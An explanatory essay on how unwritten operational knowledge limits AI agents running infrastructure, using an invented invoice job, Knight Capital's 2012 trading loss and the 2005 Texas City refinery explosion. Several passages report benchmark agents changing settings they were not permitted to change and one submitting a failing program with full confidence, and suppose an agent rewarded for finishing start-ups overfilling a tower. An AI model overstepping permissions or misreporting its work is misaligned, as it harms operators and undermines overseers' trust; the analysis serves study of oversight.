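# Undocumented Operational Knowledge as a Limit on AI Oversight of Infrastructure

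## What operational knowledge is and why much of it is never written down

Operational knowledge is what a person must know to run, repair and change a system safely, including its exceptions and the workarounds that keep it going. Power grids, payment networks, railways, factories and data centres all depend on it. Some of it is written down in manuals, diagrams and code comments, but much of it exists only in the heads of the people who maintain the equipment. That worked well enough as long as they did the work. It becomes a problem when companies give the work to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running commands or changing settings. An agent has only the records the company gives it, so it lacks the knowledge that the maintainers never wrote down.

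In an invented example, a wholesaler's computer runs a job at one o'clock every night that prices the day's orders and sends out invoices. The prices come from a file that a supplier's machine delivers, usually before midnight but sometimes as late as three at the end of the month. The scheduled run waits for the file. The job occasionally crashes, and the company's runbook, its written instructions for handling known tasks and faults, has a one-line entry for this crash: restart the job. One engineer, Marta, knows not to restart it until the new file arrives, because a restart skips the wait and uses whatever file is in the folder. If someone restarts it too early, it bills every customer at the old prices and finishes without an error message.

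Suppose the company puts an AI agent on the night watch. At ten past one on the last day of the month, the job crashes. The agent reads the runbook, restarts the job, sees it finish and closes the alert, having followed every instruction it had. Marta's rule is undocumented knowledge, which is operational knowledge that someone has but that isn't in any record available to the agent. The restarted job's reliance on the supplier's timing is a hidden dependency, which means that one part of a system relies on another in a way no record shows. The agent should have deferred, either by asking a person before acting or by handing the decision to one, but nothing it could see suggested that it needed to.

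Hidden dependencies collect in legacy systems, which are still in use but risky to change, and whose original builders have mostly left. They also occur in systems whose maintainers are still there, because downstream users can know about a dependency that the maintainer doesn't. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells the experience of an engineer named Binns, who maintained software that measures silicon wafers in a chip factory. His component collected some data purely for its own use. When he changed what it collected, people who ran other programs complained because they had come to depend on that data, which he had never published. Even fixing a bug could do harm, because programs that others had adjusted to compensate for the bug would then overcompensate.

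### Four gaps

An agent can lack a rule like Marta's for four different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some rules were never written down, so the way to learn one is to ask the person who knows it, provided somebody knows who that is. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a paper from Yahoo, describes much of a company's software practice as unwritten, including team conventions that exist only as "tribal knowledge". Coding agents do better on open-source projects, whose conventions are mostly in the project's files or in the public code the models learned from. A company's private conventions are in neither place, so the agent guesses. An engineer corrects it, it breaks another rule it had no way of knowing, and the corrections take up senior staff's time. The paper describes this cycle without measuring it and presents Yahoo's own remedy, so it is better evidence that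 the problem exists than of how large it is.

The company may instead have stale documentation, a record that was once right but no longer describes the system. For example, the runbook might have a second line, "Safe to restart after midnight," that was true until the supplier rescheduled its delivery. For an agent, this may be worse than having no line at all, because the agent could take it as permission to restart. Only a check against the running system would expose the error. Shaw describes documentation as hard to create and quick to become obsolete.

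In another version of the story, Marta did record the rule, four years ago, in an email about some wrong invoices. The email is no help if the agent cannot open her mailbox, and even with access, the agent still has to connect an old complaint about invoices with tonight's restart. People who have the right record fail at this too. Shaw repeats an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about a computer-controlled chemical reactor, with a written requirement that after a fault the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure. The programmers thought it meant the values their software set, such as the position of the valve that let in catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the software left it open, and the reactor overheated.

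Context files are short texts about a system, meant for an AI agent to read before it works on that system. They are supposed to put the relevant record where the agent will find it, but many omit the rules one would most want there. Bakal cites a survey in which only 14.5% of 2,303 context files set out constraints on governance and security.

Finally, Marta may have died without telling anyone. The rule would then be lost knowledge, which is operational knowledge that no living person or record still holds. The rule still applies to the job, but people can recover it only by studying the system or breaking it. Unwritten knowledge becomes lost when people leave or stop using it, usually without anyone noticing when it happens.

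These situations can look identical to an agent, which in each case sees a runbook with a plausible instruction. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes one that submitted a program with full confidence, though the program failed every test.

### Knowledge that resists writing

Marta could state her rule in one sentence if anybody asked, but much skilled knowledge is harder to put into words. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong idea of how she does it. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to recognise it at the bedside. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to the whole they form, and that turning attention to the cues one at a time spoils the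 performance.

Tacit knowledge is one kind of undocumented knowledge, which people show in skilled practice but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi accepted that an observer can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this helps in training. But he denied that a list of movements ever amounts to the skill, because the learner still has to find the knack of coordinating them.

Experts also leave out much of what they could have told. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports an experiment in which three surgeons taught an emergency procedure on video, opening a patient's airway through the neck, and their explanations were compared with a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In a later interview, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewers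 used structured questions. Three surgeons are a very small sample, and the list included only five decisions. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who writes runbooks by asking an expert to talk through the job, because the surgeons omitted judgements about when and whether to act more often than they omitted actions.

How much of this an AI system could pick up by recording people at work depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished relational knowledge, which is held in individual practice and exchange, from somatic knowledge, which is bodily skill, and collective knowledge, which belongs to a group. Even *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that pass on what they have recorded of their users' work, claims only that such records can capture traces of relational knowledge.

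Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, made the stronger claim that programmers chiefly produce a theory of how the program deals with its piece of the world, and that code and documents are secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it to mean the knowledge that lets a person do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it has that form. When the program must do something new, that person can also see what the new requirement resembles in the existing program. Naur thought no set of rules could replace this judgement.

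His best evidence comes from two teams that worked on a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. Some ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it entirely ineffective.

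Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His two cases, one about a compiler and one about the fault-finders for an industrial monitoring system, are too little evidence for so strong a claim. He promptly softened it by allowing attempts in exceptional situations, though he warned that they would be costly and the result uncertain. He also could not test it on an AI model that can read 200,000 lines of code in minutes. The compiler case does support the narrower claim that capable, motivated people can have the right documents and miss what matters in them. It also shows that group A, which had not managed to convey its understanding in writing, could apply it at once when given a concrete proposal.

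Naur also called a program dead once such a team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer.

### Work as described and work as done

Outside software, safety researchers make a related distinction between work as procedures and managers describe it and work as people do it. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) calls these work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and traces the idea to French ergonomists of the 1950s. Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, even in principle, because every instruction depends on conditions that change. Makers of chips and medicines come close by spending heavily to keep their conditions stable. The mismatch hardly matters when people plan their own day, because they notice it and adjust.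 It persists when the people who write a procedure work elsewhere and have outdated information about daily practice. An agent that follows their procedures starts with the same outdated information.

Giving the agent the system's history as well may not help. After a crash, Marta looks in the folder, waits if she has to, and then restarts the job. The log records only the restart, so an agent that studied a hundred past crashes would find a hundred successful restarts, some of them delayed for no recorded reason.

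Marta could have had several reasons for never adding a line to the runbook. The most common is probably that writing takes the time of someone who already knows the answer, while the benefit goes mostly to others. Habit also plays a part. Shaw cites a colleague's worry that software development is an oral tradition, in which people pass on the reasons for decisions mainly by talking. Exceptions also make a complete entry hard to write. An entry on restarting one job would have to cover late files, half-delivered files, public holidays, the week of the annual stocktaking and problems that have not happened yet, and Marta cannot tell in advance which of these a stranger will need.

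Some people also have reason to keep what they know to themselves. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor describes how the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks into American factories early in the twentieth century to extract the workers' "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge". AI has given workers more reason to withhold such knowledge. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals carry out simulated office tasks, used a language model to extract reusable know-how from the results, and asked for permission to put it in a company repository. They told some participants that human professionals would reuse it and others that AI systems would. Participants agreed less often when AI systems would reuse it, and their comments turned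 to loss of control and replacement. Those who did agree to AI reuse released their conversations with coworkers less often than their finished work or written reasoning, so the repository could miss many of the reasons for decisions if people mostly give those reasons in conversation. The participants worked in human resources, marketing, sales and management, so we can only guess how a grid operator or a mainframe programmer would choose.

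### Two senses of oversight

AI oversight of infrastructure means AI agents watching, operating or changing it, while human oversight means people supervising those agents, for instance by approving an action before the agent takes it. Missing operational knowledge can cause both kinds of oversight to fail at once.

If the wholesaler had required approval for restarts, the agent would have messaged the on-call engineer at ten past one to report the crash and request the restart that the runbook prescribes. Marta would have refused, but her colleague would have checked the same runbook and approved. The agent's decision and the colleague's review would both have relied on the same incomplete record, so both would have failed for the same reason, and the log would have shown that a person agreed. Human oversight adds protection against this kind of error only where the approver knows something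 that the agent does not, as group A did when it reviewed group B's patches. Group B would probably have approved those patches if it had reviewed them itself.

The approver's distance from the machinery matters too. Some years ago Shaw visited a chemical company that had just installed a central control room displaying data from all over the plant. It gave the company less control than expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early as they walked through the plant, by noticing a changed sound or a new smell, such as oil, and they could not hear or smell these signs from the control room. The company was still looking for a way to keep the control room without losing what operators learned on their walks. This is one visitor's recollection, from before anyone supervised AI agents, but a person who follows a plant through an agent's messages is at least as far from the machinery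 as those operators were.

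## Knight Capital, 2012: old code that nobody remembered was still live

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at the American stockbroker Knight Capital could see that the firm was building up share positions it did not want, but not which of its machines was responsible. In about 45 minutes, Knight took on positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The case shows how people who understood most of a system made a harmful change and then a harmful repair, both times because they lacked the same fact. The software involved no AI, so the case is not evidence of how AI agents behave.

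Most of what the public knows about the accident comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, the operations engineer John Allspaw warned readers not to treat the order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and it did not report what the engineers believed or why their choices made sense to them. The order gives a detailed sequence of events, but readers have to infer the staff's reasoning from their actions.

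### How the fault built up

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of that trading went through SMARS, an order router that ran on eight servers. The router took in a "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill it. Power Peg, one of the router's older functions, used a running count of the shares traded to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full.

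Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers, where a flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) could still start it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it, which cut Power Peg off from the count. Knight did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would now send child orders indefinitely.

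This did no harm for seven years because Knight no longer used the function. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a programme for small investors' orders, starting on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part. The developers meant to replace Power Peg with the new code. They also reused Power Peg's flag, so setting it to "yes" would start the new code on any server that had it.

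From 27 July, Knight installed the new version on a few servers at a time over successive days. During the rollout, the same flag meant different things on the updated servers and the others. This was safe only if no order carried the flag until all eight servers had the new version. That condition was a hidden dependency, much like the invoice job's reliance on the supplier's file, and the SEC mentions no document that recorded it. Knight had no written deployment procedures for the router.

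A speaker in *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a dialogue about programming errors, suggests adding a new kind of message and leaving the old flag alone. A server that had missed the update would then probably have rejected or ignored the unfamiliar message. Some customers might have missed the exchange's programme that morning, but that would have been a much smaller problem.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, no second technician reviewed the work, and nobody at Knight realised that this server still had Power Peg.

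### The emails and the repair

The first signs came at about 8:01, when the router was processing some early orders and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The wording of the messages would not have helped much even if someone had opened one. The reader would have learned that Power Peg, a function Knight had retired nine years earlier, was switched off, which would have seemed reassuring. To see the problem, the reader had to know that the update should have removed Power Peg, and then wonder why a message about the router still mentioned it.

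When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router never received that information. From 212 parent orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks, holding shares it had not wanted, and about $3.15 billion short in 74 others, having sold shares it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

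Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also sent no automatic alerts, could not block orders, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, it was hard to tell where the new ones had come from. Bloomberg News reported that month, citing two anonymous people, that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

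While looking for the cause, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, and they now activated the old Power Peg code on those seven servers, as they already had on the eighth. The SEC does not give the time of this step or estimate how much of the loss followed it.

Rolling back was a sensible thing to try. Knight had just installed new code, the router had malfunctioned on the first morning the code was used, and engineers routinely respond to that by restoring the last version that worked. Allspaw asks in the Kitchen Soap post whether anyone would find that surprising. But a rollback is safe only if the old version can handle the input the system now receives, and Knight had changed the meaning of the flag since the old version last ran on all the servers.

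Like the people who deployed the change, the responders did not know that the eighth server still ran the old code. If they had known, they could have updated or disconnected that server and left the other seven alone. Asking a colleague to approve the rollback would have helped only if the colleague knew about the old code on the eighth server.

### Repairs by AI agents

AI agents also make repairs based on a misunderstanding of the system. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 repair tasks, each with an hour to fix faults planted in one of three live applications. The agents included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time. Overall, agents failed 1,948 of 3,000 attempts. In 448 of these failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, and where records allowed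 a comparison, most of the changes were in a different subsystem from the fault. In another 329, the agent made every change in the reference solution but still failed a safety check, often because it later changed something it had already fixed.

An agent's efforts can leave users worse off than if it had done nothing. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of running applications while about sixty faults arrived over an hour, and compared the results with runs in which nobody intervened. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the nine agent designs increased disrupted user traffic by a quarter to a half. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four designs reduced it. Each figure averages only three runs, so the ranking of the designs is uncertain, but it would be rash to assume that an attempted repair can do no harm.

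Neither experiment tests a case like Knight's, where rolling back made the problem worse. In the two *SRE-Marathon* runs that Tian and colleagues examine most closely, rolling back was the right fix. One agent rolled back within minutes, and the service recovered. The other identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the system rejected, so it rolled back too late for it to count. An agent that had learned from many faults like these would have good reason to roll back quickly, and at Knight it would have made the same mistake as the staff.

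Some agents can undo a repair that fails and try another. According to *SREGym* (2026), another benchmark of live repairs, this ability helped one agent design achieve the highest success rate. At Knight, an agent might have noticed orders increase after the rollback and reinstalled the new code. That would have limited the damage but not cancelled the trades already made.

### What an agent with the code would have seen

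If Knight had asked an AI agent with today's abilities to review the change in July 2012, with full access to the router's code and its history, the agent could have found Power Peg, seen that the new code reused its flag, and traced the 2005 edit that separated it from the count. A good agent would probably have objected to reusing the flag, since the plan left old and new servers running side by side for several days. If Knight had then chosen a new flag, the missed server would probably have caused only minor problems.

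An agent that Knight called in on the morning of 1 August would have been in a worse position. If Knight had deleted Power Peg from the new version as it intended, an agent reading that version would have found no trace of it and might reasonably have concluded that nothing could start Power Peg. That conclusion would have been correct for the new version but wrong for the eighth server, which still ran the old one. Reading the new code more carefully would have made the agent more confident without revealing the error.

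*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash dealt with a similar gap when using AI agents to remove old flags and the code attached to them. The default value in the source code can differ from the live value, so a tool that reads only the code could make the wrong behaviour permanent. DoorDash's agent therefore looks up the live value, and an engineer confirms it before the agent edits anything. Of 50 attempted removals, 45 produced changes that engineers accepted, some after a revision. In the other five, the agent missed one or two links in a chain of dead code spread over several files.

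An agent like this could have done the cleanup that Knight put off for nine years. But it edits the shared source code, and finding out what was on the eighth server required inspecting the server itself. An agent that could log in to all eight machines could quickly compare the router's files across them, and it would not skip one out of boredom. It would still need an instruction to make the comparison, or a reason to suspect that the servers differed.

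An agent would also need to be careful about what it accepted as proof. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) studied how to check a running cloud system against its written specification. It tested agents on diagnosing faults when some of the monitoring tools had been altered to return nothing, without any error message. A standard agent completed 27.3% of the tasks, while a pair of agents that had to check each point in two different ways completed 50.0%. The experiment used an older open model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the same precaution would have been useful at Knight. If a deployment tool had reported eight successful copies, an agent could have checked the report by reading the files on each server. The SEC does not explain why Knight's technician thought the job was complete.

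An agent with access to the inbox could have read all 97 emails before the market opened, which the staff did not do. To use them, it would also have had to find out which program sent them, whether they had appeared before that week, and why they mentioned a function that Knight meant to delete. If the system had been sending the same message every day for years, ignoring it would have been reasonable. There is some evidence that agents overlook such clues. In several *SREGym* cases, agents found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit their mistaken diagnosis.

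### A failure of controls or of memory

Many engineers would say that memory had little to do with the failure. A technician missed a server, nobody checked, and the router had nothing to stop it when it went wrong. The SEC took a similar view, noting that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the accident. In a press release, the SEC (2013) named "two critical technology missteps", the code move in 2005 and the faulty deployment in 2012, and listed the controls that Knight lacked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) cites Knight as an example of how checks on individual features can miss faults that a deployment inherits.

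This reading is right about how the accident began. A script that compared the eight servers would have found the one that differed, even if whoever ran it had never heard of Power Peg. The usual retelling also overstates the role of memory. People at Knight did know about Power Peg in 2012, because they planned to delete it. As far as the order shows, nobody ever knew that the eighth server still had the code or that the 2005 change had broken it. If so, these facts were neither undocumented knowledge nor lost knowledge, since both require that somebody knew them at some point.

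Knight's older decisions explain better than the missing check why one uncopied file cost $460 million. J. R. Varma's October 2013 blog post on jrvarma.in, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, called the missed server "perhaps least egregious" of three failures and the untested change of 2005 the biggest. With a working count, Power Peg would have stopped once each order was filled. Varma recommends testing all code that stays in a system, even if nobody uses it. That is sound advice, but it depends on someone tracking which unused code can still run, and Knight had no procedure for that.

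Missing knowledge also explains the staff's response better than missing deployment checks do. By 9:30 the deployment was over, and the staff had to decide what to do about a machine whose behavior they did not understand. They had 97 emails that pointed towards the cause and a standard repair that made the problem worse. To understand the emails or the effect of the repair, they needed to know what was installed on the eighth server.

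Even so, the most useful safeguards would have worked without that knowledge. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Varma thought it absurd to expect checks inside code that only other code calls. The SEC's position is more convincing, because the router was the last point where Knight could stop an order before it reached the market. A limit there would have caught thousands of trades on one order, whether the cause was Power Peg or something nobody had thought of.

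Stopping the router by hand would also have worked. The SEC found that technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and an agent in their place would have needed a rule for when to stop and ask. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which chose to halt trading for several hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Critics called that halt unnecessary, just as others had called Knight reckless for carrying on. Allspaw and three colleagues regarded the halt as a success because the exchange accepted a guaranteed loss while its staff worked out what was wrong. Knight's staff kept the router connected while they looked for the fault, so the unwanted trades kept accumulating.

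## Texas City refinery, 2005: procedures and instruments that did not describe the plant

Unlike Knight's staff, who had no written deployment procedure, operators at the BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a detailed procedure and many instruments, but both described the plant inaccurately. On 23 March 2005, while restarting a section of the refinery after a month of maintenance, the operators pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

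The fullest account of the accident is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which draws on 370 interviews and the plant's computer records. The case shows what information an AI agent would have had if BP had put one in charge that morning, but it cannot show how the agent would have behaved, because AI played no part in the accident.

### How the tower overflowed

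The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and separated raffinate, a liquid used in making petrol and jet fuel, into a lighter and a heavier part. Pumps fed raffinate in near the middle, and a furnace heated the liquid from the bottom. The lighter part rose as vapour and left through a pipe at the top. The heavier part collected at the bottom. A pump sent some of it back through the furnace and the rest through a valve to storage tanks.

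The written procedure told operators to fill the bottom of the tower to about 6.5 feet, set the outlet valve to "automatic" so that it would hold the level there, and then heat the liquid slowly. The night crew began filling at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the level instrument read 99%, which should have meant about 9 feet. The tower actually held about 13. They left the outlet valve shut for the day shift, whose operator opened it for three minutes, shut it again and restarted the feed at 9:51. The Board later worked out how much liquid the tower held as the morning went on:

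| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Night filling | 99% (9.0 feet) | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.7 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8.0 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

At about 12:40, the pressure rose and the operators became concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving the tower. They began to open the outlet valve, and liquid started flowing out at 12:59. Opening the valve was the right step, but it came too late and at first made things worse, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents heated quickly and expanded.

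At 1:14, liquid spilled into the vapour pipe at the top. Its weight forced open the relief valves near the bottom of the pipe, and almost 52,000 gallons flowed towards a drum whose stack opened into the air. Liquid shot from the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors who were not needed for the start-up and were in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

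### Why the reading fell as the tower filled

The level instrument measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. It weighed a metal body that hung in the liquid. As the liquid rose, it supported more of the body's weight, and the instrument converted the drop in measured weight into a level.

Once the liquid covered the body completely, adding more did not change the reading, which then depended on the liquid's density. Hot raffinate is less dense than cold raffinate and supports less of the body's weight, so the reading drifted down as the furnace warmed the tower. From its tests, the Board calculated that the instrument would read 78% when fully submerged in raffinate at 300°F, the same reading the operators saw just before the overflow.

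Correct calibration for hot raffinate would have prevented the false level reading, but nobody had updated the instrument's data sheet since 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. The sheet was kept in an engineer's office, and technicians said they did not have access to it. To the operator, the 88% reading looked like any other measurement, and nothing on the control board indicated that the instrument was under almost 90 feet of liquid.

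The other ways of checking the level failed too. For years, the sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid directly, had been too dirty to read. The first of two high-level alarms sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but operators routinely filled past its limit and expected it to sound. The second alarm was independent of the level instrument and should have sounded at about 7.9 feet. It never did, and nobody noticed, partly because neither the procedure nor the training materials gave that level. The day operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

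Some maintenance records, unlike the data sheet, were false from the start. They included several closed work orders for the second alarm, although maintenance workers told the Board that nobody had completed the repairs. The day before the start-up, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. An agent that read these records would have concluded that the alarm worked and, like the operator, could have taken its silence to mean that nothing was wrong. One closed order showed no charge for labour or parts, which an agent with access to the maintenance system could have found if it had a reason to look.

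### Handover and staffing

The man who filled the tower overnight worked from a small control room beside the unit. He did not mark off the procedure's completed steps, and he left about an hour before his shift ended, after briefly describing his work to the night operator in the central control room. The only addition to the log was one line about the crew bringing in some raffinate to "pack" the unit, refinery jargon for filling it.

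The day operator read that line and spoke to the night operator, who had not done the filling and could add little. The day operator concluded that only the tower contained liquid, but the night crew had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers. He knew from experience that the tower level dropped when the pumps started and this equipment filled up, so he expected the reading to fall.

The day operator kept the outlet valve shut because of another misunderstanding. Managers at a morning meeting believed that the storage tanks were full and that the start-up would not go ahead, but nobody told the operators. A colleague then told the day operator by phone and radio where to send the products, and neither of them wrote the instructions down. The colleague thought he had said to send the light raffinate into the heavy raffinate's line, but the operator understood that he should not send any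 heavy raffinate to storage.

The operator was also running two other units from the same control board. BP had estimated that routine work on all three took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting start-ups. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. A 2001 review had called for two board operators at any planned start-up, but managers did not apply this to the raffinate section. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and BP did not replace him with anyone experienced on it.

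These conditions are a fair argument for using an AI agent, which would not tire and could watch three units at once. But the agent would have started the day with the same line in the log, and would have known about the spoken instruction only if someone had passed it on correctly.

### Nineteen start-ups

The Board examined computer records of 19 start-ups of this section from April 2000 through the day of the accident. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level stayed within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limits in only one start-up. Over the 19 start-ups, the liquid level in the tower was above the high-level alarm for more than 50 hours and below the low-level alarm for about five.

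Operators did this because the level often swung sharply during a start-up. If it fell too far, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid, which could damage the furnace tubes, and a safety device would shut the furnace down and halt the start-up. The procedure had no instructions for handling these swings, so operators kept extra liquid in the tower, often worked the outlet valve by hand, and taught newer staff to do the same. Managers certified the procedure as up to date every year despite this gap between the written steps (work-as-imagined) and what operators did (work-as-done).

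However, the veterans passed on incomplete knowledge. They knew the danger of too little liquid in the tower but not of too much. Their training did not cover overfilling, and the unit's operating limits set no maximum level for the tower. The knowledge did exist elsewhere in the company. In February 1994, under the previous owner, Amoco, another tower in the same unit had overfilled while its level reading stayed at 91%, releasing a large cloud of vapour. Amoco investigated and wrote a report, but several of the resulting tasks were never finished.

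BP and the Board disagreed about what the departures from procedure meant. EHS Today's *BP* (2005), a trade-press article, reports that BP's final report treated it as a critical factor in the explosion that staff did not follow established procedures. The Board replied that managers had accepted such departures for years and let staff skip or rewrite steps without assessing the risk.

BP was probably right that following the procedure would have prevented this explosion. The false reading never fell below 78%, so a valve set to hold the level at 50% would have opened and let liquid out. But the Board explained why experienced people did not follow it. If BP had simply ordered them to obey the procedure, the swings would have continued and the furnace would still have been at risk.

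### Following the procedure or copying the operators

ENEOS Materials has used AI to control a working column of this kind since 2022. An AI agent in charge at Texas City would have had two obvious guides, the written procedure and the records of earlier start-ups.

If the agent had followed the procedure, it would probably have avoided the disaster on 23 March. On another day, the liquid level would have swung too low and the furnace would have shut down, as any experienced operator could have predicted. After a few such failures, managers would have been tempted to let the operators override the agent or to retrain it on what the operators did.

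The procedure also lacked instructions the agent needed. It covered only a continuous start-up and had no steps for resuming one that another crew had begun hours earlier, or for redirecting the products if a tank was full. The separate list of operating limits still gave the tower's maximum pressure as 70 pounds per square inch, although BP had cut it to 40 in 2003, so an agent that relied on the list would have greatly overestimated its margin for error.

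An agent that learned from the records would have copied the operators' habit of overfilling the tower, because they nearly always did it and no start-up before the last one had ended in an explosion. Another ten years of similar records would only have made the agent more confident. If its designers had rewarded it for completing start-ups, it would have had even more reason to keep the level high, because a low level could stop a start-up and the records showed no harm from a high one.

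The records also did not show how dangerous the habit was. The level instrument could not register levels above 100%, so its readings could not distinguish a slightly overfull tower from one that was nearly full to the top. The Board determined that the liquid rose higher on 23 March than in any earlier start-up. The earlier start-ups ended safely because liquid left the tower before it filled, but the operators had no rule to ensure this.

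Asking the day operator would have solved only part of the problem. He could have explained the risk to the furnace, which no document described. But if the agent had asked whether 97% was a safe level, he would probably have said yes. He told investigators that he considered 97% normal and thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the instrument's range.

The agent would have done better to ask what each way of working protected against. The operators' habit protected the furnace, while the procedure's 50% level kept the liquid where the instrument could measure it, whether or not that was its purpose. Anyone who gave up that protection needed another way to tell how much liquid was in the tower.

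### Comparing flow in with flow out

The plant already had the data to calculate a mass balance, also called a material balance. Liquid that enters a tower and does not leave must still be inside it, so the amount in the tower grows at the rate of flow in minus flow out.

At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, since the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even with that error, the readings implied a surplus of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour. The tower was 12.5 feet across and held about 22 barrels per foot of height, so the liquid would rise about 30 feet an hour. It would cover the level instrument's five-foot span in ten minutes, but an hour later the level reading had gone down.

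The missing liquid could not all have left as vapour. Light raffinate made up about 40% of the feed in normal operation, and even if that much had left the tower, the level would still have risen by about 15 feet an hour. On the morning of the accident, the tower was not yet separating anything.

Someone without long experience of the plant could do this check, because it needs only two flow readings and the width of the tower, which anyone could have looked up. After the accident, the Board made a similar calculation in a spreadsheet from the plant's recorded flows. The day operator had not learned to do this calculation, the procedure did not mention it, and the control system showed the flows in and out on separate screens. The Board recommended that BP show the balance on the control board. An agent could have read both flows at once, but it would still have had to do the calculation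 and take the result seriously when the level reading, the silent alarm and the operator all suggested that nothing was wrong.

The control system showed the outlet valve fully shut while the flow meter showed more than 4,000 barrels a day passing through the valve. At least one of the two had to be wrong, which was reason enough to check the other readings.

A balance can fail if the flow readings are bad enough. In July 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, also pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut, and the readings for the tower's level, valve position and outflow were all inaccurate. A false outflow reading close to the inflow would have hidden the surplus. Small meter errors accumulate, so the method is better at catching a large surplus over a few hours than a slow drift over weeks. A balance gives the amount of liquid in the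 tower, but the liquid's height also depends on its temperature. In the Board's model, heating alone raised the level from 143 feet to 161.

These limits would have mattered little at Texas City because the surplus was huge. The agent could have stopped the feed without knowing which instrument was wrong. Henry Kister, a distillation expert whom the Board cites, advised against continuing any start-up without a reliable level reading. Stopping the pumps at half past ten would have delayed BP for some time while people investigated.

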